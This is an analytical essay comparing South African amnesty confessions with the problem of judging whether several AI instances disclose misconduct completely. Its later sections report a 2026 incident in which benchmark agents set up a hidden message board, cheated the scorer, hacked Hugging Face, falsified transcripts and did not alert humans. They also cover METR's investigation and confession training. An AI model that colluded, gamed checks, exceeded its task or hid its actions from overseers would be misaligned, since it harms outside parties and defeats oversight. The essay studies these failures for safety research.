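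If the men decide separately, each has a 0.6 chance of keeping quiet about a real omission, and the chance that all five do so is 0.6 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.08. If they have nothing to hide, they are certain to reveal nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, weighs these two explanations of the silence against each other. If *s* is the chance that everyone keeps quiet about a real omission, then starting from even odds the rule gives:

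P(omission, given silence) = *s* / (1 + *s*)

| How the confessors behave | *s* | Chance of an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Five men decide separately | 0.08 | 7% |
| Five men act as one | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| Five men, coordination as likely as not | 0.34 | 25% |
| Any number of men, coordination as likely as not | never below 0.30 | never below 23% |

Five men who coordinated their confessions give the panel no more reassurance than a single confessor would. When the panel does not know whether they coordinated, *s* is the average of its values for coordinated and independent confessors. Adding confessors lowers the chance that independent men would all keep quiet, but not the chance that a coordinated group would, so a hundred applicants would reassure the panel only slightly more than five.

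Testimony from one outsider would help more than testimony from all five men. Suppose a policeman from another unit, who has had no contact with the five, is just as likely to know the fact and reveal it. If he does not mention it either, the chance of an omission falls from 25 to 17 per cent.

The calculation assumes that a colluding group, acting as one, still has a 40 per cent chance of telling the truth, which is generous. If such a group would never tell the truth, its silence would be no evidence that the confession was complete. With a 50 per cent chance of coordination, there would then still be a 35 per cent chance of an omission after five men had stayed silent.

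### Why witnesses need to be independent

Philosophers have studied a closely related problem, which is how much agreement between witnesses who are not very reliable should count as evidence. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that such witnesses can make a story highly probable if they tell it independently, because there are so many possible false stories that two false witnesses would rarely pick the same one. Lewis also saw that this fails if the witnesses confer. If agreement alone were enough, unreliable reporters would serve the truth when they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement" (Lewis, quoted in Olsson 2002, *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*).

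Lewis's reasoning also helps to detect coordination. Applicants in two Eastern Cape cases told the same false story about plastic bags and the river, and Lewis's reasoning explains why this points to a shared source.

Olsson counts two witnesses as independent if, once we know whether the reported fact is true, learning what one said does not change our estimate of what the other will say. Security policemen who shared a lawyer or had discussed an operation for years often failed this test. Even if the panel had known that there was no order, hearing one man claim there was would have given it reason to expect the same claim from his colleague. For Olsson, witnesses' agreement still provides some support if one has slightly influenced the other, but less than if they were independent.

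A model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann can be used to calculate how much less a second statement adds when the witnesses are not independent. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) explains that in this model a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random, as if by flipping a coin. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a general ordered a killing, and each policeman is as likely to be reliable as unreliable. If one policeman says there was an order, the chance rises to 56 per cent. A second, independent statement raises it to 79 per cent. If the two men have the same background, so that either both are reliable or neither is, the second statement raises it to only 68 per cent. If the second man simply copies the first, the chance stays at 56 per cent.

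An amnesty applicant needed an order and had a reason to claim one, so a coin flip is a poor model of his testimony. If unreliable policemen always say that there was an order, and the two men are either both reliable or both unreliable, the first man's statement raises the chance that there was an order to 46 per cent and the second man's adds nothing. Much of the testimony about orders came from men in roughly this position.

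Agreement between independent witnesses can still be strong evidence, especially when they report something surprising. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss cases in which several independent witnesses make an unlikely story more credible than a likely one. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues that such agreement can restore the credibility a witness lost by saying something improbable.

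People seem to understand that independence matters once they know that sources lack it. Madsen and colleagues gave participants several reports supporting the same claim, then told them that the sources shared a background. The participants then rated the sources as less reliable, as the model predicts. The Amnesty Committee had difficulty discovering such connections, and could depend on a chance remark like De Kock's about Radebe to do so.

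Olsson, and separately Bovens and Hartmann, proved that no measure of coherence (how well a set of statements fits together) guarantees that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* summarises the proofs. Some philosophers dispute what the proofs hold constant when they compare sets of statements.

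Testing for completeness raises a more basic difficulty, because coherence depends only on what the witnesses said, not on what they left out. Leaving things out can even make a confession more likely to be accurate throughout, other things being equal, because each extra claim might be false.

Unanimous agreement can also be a reason for doubt. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. One line-up in a hundred, however, is so biased that 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If the court starts from an even chance of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make it 95 per cent certain. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, certainty peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous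 witnesses are weaker evidence than three. That many honest witnesses would hardly ever all agree, so their unanimity suggests that something went wrong.

A statistics blog post with the same main title, *Too good to be true*, called the conclusions mostly reasonable but somewhat exaggerated, and said they probably relied heavily on an assumption of independence. The model does treat every line-up as either completely fair or badly biased for all the witnesses, and real procedures are messier.

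The line-up result applies to matching details more than to matching silence. Honest policemen would be unlikely to agree to the minute on the time of an interrogation ten years earlier, so perfect agreement would suggest that they had discussed it. But if they have nothing further to disclose, they will all be silent. Additional silences may therefore stop making an omission less likely, but they never make it more likely.

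### When it pays to disclose

The first calculation assumed that each man had a 40 per cent chance of revealing the hidden fact. In reality, the chance would depend on what he stood to gain or lose.

Suppose that amnesty is worth 100 to an applicant and that disclosing a further fact, such as a colleague's torture of the victim, would take away 20 through shame and lost friendships. If he discloses it and gets amnesty, he is left with 80. If he keeps quiet, he has 100 unless someone else reveals the fact, in which case the Committee refuses him amnesty and he has nothing. If *p* is the chance that someone else reveals it, silence is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average, so disclosure is the better choice once *p* passes 20 per cent.

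Suppose each co-applicant has a 5 per cent chance of revealing the fact. With four others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent, so the applicant does better by keeping quiet. With five others it is 22.6 per cent, and he does better by disclosing. Once the other men work this out too, each has to expect his colleagues to disclose, which makes his own silence much riskier. A group close to the threshold can therefore switch quickly from silence to disclosure, but a few believable promises of silence can prevent this. For operations that De Kock knew about, his decision to talk pushed *p* far above the 20 per cent threshold.

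A shared lawyer lowers *p* even if he behaves properly. When he asks his clients about conflicts between their drafts, they learn what the others intend to say and have less reason to fear a surprise. If this reduces each man's chance of revealing the fact from 5 to 3 per cent, the chance that at least one of five others reveals it falls from 22.6 to about 14 per cent, and silence is again the better choice. If the five all make the same choice on their lawyer's advice, the chance is only 5 per cent.

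The Committee also had to believe whoever revealed the fact. If it did so only half the time, disclosure would be an applicant's better choice only if *p* exceeded 40 per cent, which would require ten co-applicants instead of five. An applicant whose concealment was exposed might still not lose everything, as Willem Coetzee's partial amnesty in the Simelane case showed.

An applicant had to disclose only the facts of the incident he applied for, which removed this pressure for every other crime. Suppose a policeman had confessed to one killing and kept quiet about another. If a colleague revealed the second killing, the panel could not refuse him amnesty for the first. He could still be prosecuted for the second, but if he put the chance of a conviction at 5 per cent and valued his freedom at 100, he expected to lose 5 by keeping quiet, compared with 20 by confessing. This is consistent with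 the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's finding that applicants left out incidents they thought the state had little interest in.

Parliament could have made any serious concealed crime a ground for refusing amnesty. If a policeman had worked with twenty men on various operations, and each man had a 5 per cent chance of exposing him, the chance that at least one would do so would have been 64 per cent. Such a rule might also have deterred some applications. A man with one killing that prosecutors knew about and nine that they did not might have preferred to stand trial for the one, and the victim's family would have lost his confession.

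### Leniency for the first to confess

Jenkins (2007), in *‘They have built a legal system without punishment’*, points out that no other country has repeated South Africa's amnesty process, so it can't be compared with a version that had different rules. Competition law offers a partial comparison. Companies that secretly fix prices face much the same choice as policemen who have agreed on a story, and governments have designed leniency schemes to make the companies distrust each other.

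The United States Department of Justice gives full leniency only to the first cartel member that qualifies. The European Commission's 2006 leniency notice offers the first company complete immunity from fines. The next company to add significant evidence can have its fine cut by 30 to 50 per cent, and those that follow get smaller reductions.

In South Africa, the tenth policeman to confess could receive the same amnesty as the first, so a team lost nothing by preparing its applications together and filing them on the last day. Under the rule used in cartel cases, only the first of six men to confess could have benefited. Each would have had a reason to reach the authorities before his colleagues had agreed on a version of events, and one lawyer could hardly have represented all six.

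But a race rewards speed more than completeness. The first man to confess can blame the others, who have less to gain from correcting him once full leniency has been granted. Reducing penalties for later applicants who provide useful new evidence helps with this problem. Competition authorities can also often check a confession against emails, invoices and prices, whereas the Security Branch had destroyed most of its records. The first to confess may be one of the worst offenders. A commander like De Kock, who knew more than anyone else, would have had the most to offer, while his subordinates went on trial. Amnesty for only one man per killing would also have been very hard to reconcile with the political settlement that produced the Act.

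American cartel policy also lets a company already facing punishment for one cartel earn a lower penalty by reporting a different one. This rule would have been easier to borrow. An equivalent could have let policemen who were on trial or had been refused amnesty earn a reward by revealing killings nobody had asked about. It would have worked only while prosecutors were still bringing cases, and they brought very few after the amnesty process.

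### Questioning pairs of liars

Another way to test a shared account is to ask each person about something the group did not prepare for. In an experiment reported in *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2009), pairs of people said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had, and others were lying. An interviewer questioned each person alone, starting with general questions that the liars would have expected. The interviewer then asked about space and time, such as where the two had sat relative to the front door and how long the food had taken to arrive. Finally, each person was asked to draw the restaurant's layout.

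Lying pairs agreed with each other as much as truthful pairs did on the expected questions, but less on the unexpected ones. Vrij and his colleagues could correctly classify up to 80 per cent of liars and truth-tellers by how closely each pair's answers matched, and the drawings worked best.

*Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviewed twenty studies of group lying. Later experiments with adults and children mostly confirmed the effect of unexpected questions, and those that used the answers to classify participants were right about 60 to 100 per cent of the time. In one study, though, truthful groups were more consistent on expected questions as well. According to the review, ordinary questions fail because liars prepare a simple joint story and repeat it, whereas truth-tellers reconstruct what happened from memory and add, drop or change details.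 Lying groups are therefore often as consistent as truthful ones, and sometimes more so.

Interviewers have trouble using unexpected questions on the spot. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested 120 people individually. Half of them walked between two buildings on a university campus to collect boxes, and half only pretended to have done so. Ten trained interviewers asked either expected questions, unexpected questions about planning, or unexpected questions about space and time. The unexpected questions did not help the interviewers beat chance at telling the two groups apart. People who read the transcripts instead did better with the unexpected questions, particularly those about space and time.

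Parkhouse and Ormerod also describe a dispute over an earlier meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies and put the accuracy of this general approach at 71 per cent. When critics separated the results by method, statistical classification of coded transcripts was right 78 per cent of the time and human judges were right 62 per cent of the time. An amnesty panel would therefore have done better to compare written answers afterwards than to rely on its impression of a witness.

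The lying pairs in these experiments had invented a whole event, but Khubeka's interrogators really had driven her to a shooting range and questioned her there. They could have drawn the building accurately and still left out the shot. Unexpected questions would have had to be about the period the panel suspected, such as where each man was standing when she fell, who touched her first and what they talked about on the way home. The lying pairs also had only a short time to prepare, while the policemen had ten years or more.

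### Which checks would have helped

Separate questioning is the easiest check, and the experiments suggest that it should be done early and transcribed. Amnesty applicants could instead listen to one another before testifying. In the example of the five confessors, if separate interviews had cut the chance of coordination from 50 to 20 per cent, the chance of an omission would have fallen from 25 to about 15 per cent. But people also remember more when they hear others talk, as Meyer did at the hearing on the Johannesburg bombings. An investigator can get both benefits by questioning everyone alone first and bringing them together later.

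Sealed statements would protect those first interviews. Each applicant would write down what he knew, and the Commission would keep his statement from the others until all of them had committed to an account. De Kock's lawyer achieved something similar by keeping the application from former colleagues, but that protection was gone by the 1999 hearings. Sealing does not prevent men from repeating a story they agreed on beforehand. It can also hold an applicant to a lie he told out of fear and now wants to correct, so he would need one chance to do so without penalty.

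A separate lawyer can challenge a commander's version on a subordinate's behalf, as Lamey did for the constables in the Simelane case. Separate lawyers help less when all the applicants need the same finding, as at Nelspruit. A lawyer for every applicant would also have been expensive, and some men trusted the lawyer their colleagues had chosen. One private meeting between each man and an independent lawyer would have been a cheaper safeguard. The lawyer could have explained what the man risked by withholding a fact that his colleagues might reveal.

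Holding back evidence until a witness has given his account probably offers the most benefit for the effort involved. Vernham and colleagues describe an experiment in which interviewers did this with groups of suspects. Lying groups contradicted the evidence, themselves and each other more than truthful groups did. At its private inquiries, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission showed witnesses the file first, so they could limit their admissions to what was in it. An Al Qaeda manual that British police found in 2000 similarly advises a prisoner who hears that his comrades have talked to agree with what they said and add nothing.

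This can work with little evidence, as long as applicants cannot tell how much investigators have. The man with four co-applicants faced an 18.5 per cent chance of exposure, just too low to make him talk. A further 2 per cent chance that investigators already had proof would raise it above 20 per cent, which would be enough. Evidence like the bullet in Khubeka's skull is most useful if applicants have to explain the death before they learn that anyone has found the bullet. Fairness requires that applicants eventually see the evidence and have time to answer it, but this can happen after they give their account.

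If the state could revoke amnesty for a deliberate and material omission, applicants would still be under pressure to disclose after the hearing. If new evidence had a 2 per cent chance of emerging each year, the chance over twenty years would be about 33 per cent, enough by itself to make disclosure the better choice. The excavation at Post Chalmers, for example, took place roughly a decade after the policemen applied for amnesty.

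Revocation could also discourage later confessions. A man who had concealed where a body was buried would risk his amnesty by telling the family, and any former colleague who knew could blackmail him. The law would have to protect people who corrected their own accounts before anyone else did. Revocation would also need prosecutors who acted on it. The six Cradock officers never received amnesty for the murders and died without standing trial, so the threat of losing amnesty might not have frightened them much.

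### Honest differences of memory

All these checks would produce more contradictions, and a panel that treated every contradiction as a lie would refuse amnesty to many honest applicants. If each of five truthful applicants has a 10 per cent chance of misremembering a particular point, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will get it wrong. A group that had rehearsed its account would agree on the point. Honest applicants would soon learn to compare notes before the hearing, so the panel would encourage the coordination it was trying to detect.

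Research on memory supports this concern. Vernham and colleagues report that people recalling an event again often remember things they left out before, and that this happens more with true accounts than with false ones. One member of a group can also cause others to misremember. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, an experiment with repeated interviews, innocent suspects were somewhat less consistent about peripheral details than about central ones. Liars were still less consistent than truth-tellers under focused questioning, so inconsistency is some evidence of lying, though far from proof.

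A panel could respond to a contradiction by asking more questions, and refuse amnesty only if the applicant stood to gain from the false version. Brits and Swart would have failed this test at Nelspruit, because they needed Leballo to have been robbing for the ANC. De Kock might have passed it in the Maponya case, where the majority identified no clear reason for him to lie about Pienaar.

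## Several AI instances accounting for the same conduct

A company that develops an AI model can be in much the same position as the Amnesty Committee. It can run thousands of copies of a language model at once from the same weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own context, which holds its instructions and the steps it has taken so far. Many instances work as agents, using tools for hours or days with little supervision. If several agents break a rule together, the company may ask each of them what it did and knew, perhaps offering something in return for a frank answer. It then has to judge whether the answers leave anything out.

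An instance's only record of its own run is its context. A fresh copy can't testify about what another copy did, so the developer has to restore the saved context and question the instance from there. The developer can repeat this as often as it likes, and the instance won't remember the earlier sessions, as a policeman questioned repeatedly by a panel would. If an instance that took part in a break-in would admit it in one answer out of ten, fifty attempts would produce at least one admission 99.5 per cent of the time.

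The developer would still have to check any admission. If an innocent instance falsely confessed in one answer out of fifty, fifty attempts would produce at least one false confession 64 per cent of the time. Repeated questioning also wouldn't help if training had made the model certain never to admit something.

### Omitting the same thing without conferring

The policemen usually aligned their accounts through some contact with one another. AI instances may also share files or message channels, but their accounts can match without any contact. If training has rewarded a model for leaving a certain kind of shortcut out of its reports, every copy will tend to leave it out. Questioning the copies separately stops them from repeating one another's answers, but their accounts are still not independent.

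Shared weights could also weaken the fear of exposure. In the earlier example of co-applicants, a man was better off disclosing once enough of his colleagues might talk. An instance weighing the same choice could assume that copies in its position would decide as it did, so if it kept quiet, they probably would too. In practice, copies differ because they have different contexts and models choose their words partly at random.

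The developer's advantages over an amnesty panel also depend on the logs of what the instances did being complete, and on the model not recognising the questioning as a test, which it might do if the situation looks artificial.

| Advantage | If the model recognises a test | If the logs are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Asking one instance many times | Every answer shows only how the model behaves in tests | Still useful, unless the saved context has gaps too |
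| Keeping instances apart | Each may recognise the test and give the same guarded answer | The developer can't be sure they were apart |
| Comparing answers with logs | Still useful for what the instances did before the test | A missing action looks like one that never happened |

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many contacted each other and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation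 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets could not be broken into using the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed that they could see other agents' activity in a shared store of software packages. One of them began creating folders there with messages as their names. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

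Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining it improperly, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents spent days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions.

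METR could examine the agents' motives because it had their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It used AI to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 joined mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 mainly because of solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

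The agents organised themselves quickly. One of them, PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents recruited others to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks, choosing recruits that had little budget left. One recruit reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Some instances may also have thought alike without conferring. Two agents introduced personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently independently, although any agent might have thought of this after seeing an overcrowded message board.

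Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six, and none of them did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to reach anyone. Others complained on the message board instead.

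This is striking evidence that the agents did not report one another, but the 1,300 observations are not independent, because most of the agents ran on the same model, had similar tasks and could read the same messages. Nobody asked the agents what was happening, so METR's investigation did not test whether an agent that volunteers nothing would still answer a direct question honestly.

### Measuring what the transcripts left out

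METR could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore had plenty of documents but not their main witness, whereas the Amnesty Committee had many witnesses and few documents.

But they could measure how complete their documents were without relying on anyone's account. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. By then OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three to an author in those transcripts. OpenAI later traced six. It repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

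OpenAI then provided a larger set of transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, identified the probable author of six more and could not trace one. It concluded that it now had just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The ANC's list of dead MK members gave the Truth and Reconciliation Commission a comparable check. But the Committee could not make the Eastern Transvaal applicants explain the names missing from their applications, whereas METR could ask OpenAI for more transcripts.

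METR's test could reveal gaps only if the message had survived. Agents had obtained administrator rights by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, and might have been able to delete messages. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, so that the record did not show what had happened. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out more skilful ones.

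Other gaps were innocent. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent whose computing environment had reset, wiping part of its transcript and its memory of that period. The agent later noticed messages it had written but did not remember sending. If a developer had asked it for a full account, it could have left out those messages without intending to deceive.

The 90 per cent figure also applies only within limits OpenAI set. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start but says nearly all its transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI had described unauthorised message boards in training since May, and said agents kept compromising its systems after 13 July. The Committee's reading of "relevant facts" had limited disclosure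 in a similar way.

OpenAI could also redact the findings, although METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* were not satisfied. One argued that nobody should call an investigation independent if the company under investigation controls access and can redact the result.

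### Using a participant to investigate

The transcripts were so long that METR delegated most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Similarly, the first police officer to investigate the ambush at Piet Retief had taken part in it. The comparison is a little unfair to METR, because the instances it used had not attacked anyone and had no obvious penalty to avoid, though they did share weights with some of the attackers.

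METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second instance to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

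This is the closest the investigation came to testing whether a model would shield other instances. METR saw no clear lie and had no specific evidence that either instance had played down the deception on purpose, but it was not confident that it would have caught an instance that did. Sol also made ordinary mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for a chart, so poor judgement could explain the lenient summaries just as well as sympathy for other agents could.

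Sol also produced the count of agents that considered alerting humans. METR removed some false positives, but Sol may have missed other cases, as it did when searching for falsified entries. An obvious precaution would be to repeat the search with a model from another developer. That model would be more independent, but not completely, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

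### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to disclose their own misconduct. The model first answers a user's request as usual and is then told to write a confession. The confession must list every instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one and note any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model can earn one reward for cheating and another for admitting it.

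OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It marked each sentence with the required number whether or not the count was right, then admitted in its confession that it had not followed the instruction. Averaged across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4 per cent of the time. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, in which case the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. It would be 8.8 per cent if the model misbehaved in half its answers.

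In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the scorer, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happens because a truthful account is easier to produce than a consistent false one. This explanation works less well for omissions, since leaving something out requires no elaborate story. The confession's format helps here, because a model that conceals a broken instruction has to either say that it complied or leave the instruction off the list.

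According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. This makes deception less of a worry, but confusion could affect every copy in the same way. Suppose five instances do the same task, and each has a 4.4 per cent chance of breaking an instruction without confessing. All five would do so about once in six million cases if their mistakes were independent, but 4.4 per cent of the time if the same ambiguities always misled them all.

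In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) further examined the effect of training and made a preliminary comparison between confessions and monitoring a model's chain of thought. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), they compare confession to an "anonymous tip line" where a model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for what it did. These terms are more generous than amnesty, which spared a policeman punishment but not shame. The researchers hypothesize that such training will produce maximally honest confessions.

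*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this method trains the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so training for honesty could in theory make that work worse. The paper's method puts an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that stays switched off while the model works. Training the adapter therefore cannot change how the main model behaves. However, the adapter still runs on top of the main model's weights, so it may miss the same things the main model misses.

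OpenAI's confession covers only the model's own last answer. An agent on the message board that had shared stolen credentials but never used them could have confessed to that accurately without mentioning the hundreds of agents that had used them. To learn what a group did, a developer would also have to ask each instance what it knew about the others, and train it to answer that question honestly.

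### Offering something in return

A developer could go further and offer a model something in return for admitting misconduct, such as a promise to preserve its weights or to consider its objections before retraining it. In South Africa, the generals' conditional promise gave policemen a reason to describe their crimes as authorised. Similarly, a developer that forgave only misunderstood instructions would give instances a reason to report misunderstandings. If it rewarded every admission, it would also encourage false ones.

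A model would have to care about the offer and believe it. Confession training does not show that either is possible, because its "reward" is a score used to adjust the weights, not something the model receives and keeps. OpenAI's treatment of the research model might also make later offers less credible. One LessWrong commenter worried that deactivating it would teach future AIs not to get caught and not to submit to the developer. OpenAI had an obvious reason to shut down a model whose instances had attacked another company, but a promise of preservation would be hard to believe if developers normally did the opposite.

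Leniency for the first to confess would probably divide AI instances less than it divides companies in a price-fixing cartel, because if the developer retrains the model, the change affects every later copy, whichever instance confessed first. A reward specific to one run might work better, since some agents on the message board hesitated to give up their own chance of passing. But several then gave it up for the group, which suggests that a private reward might not be enough to make an instance inform on the others. Those agents were helping one another pass a test, though, and they might behave differently if they had to choose between disclosure and punishment.

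### How far the comparison holds

The South African cases are most useful for judging evidence, since several AI instances can all leave out the same thing, as the policemen did. Agents on the message board also treated other agents' approval as permission, much as Vlakplaas policemen inferred authority from what the unit usually did.

The comparison is more misleading about motives. A policeman who kept quiet about a murder usually knew about it and feared prison or losing his friends. An instance may be silent because it lost the relevant part of its context or never learned what the others did, and nobody has established that it fears anything. A developer who assumes that several silent instances are protecting one another could mistake a gap in the records for a conspiracy.

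A developer can also retrain a model until it confesses more often, whereas the Commission could not alter its witnesses. Retraining might make the model more honest, or teach it which admissions the scorer expects. To tell the difference, the developer needs cases where it already knows what the instances did and the model has no sign that anyone is checking. The Hugging Face transcripts could supply some of these cases, but the research model's developer would first have to make that model available for questioning again.
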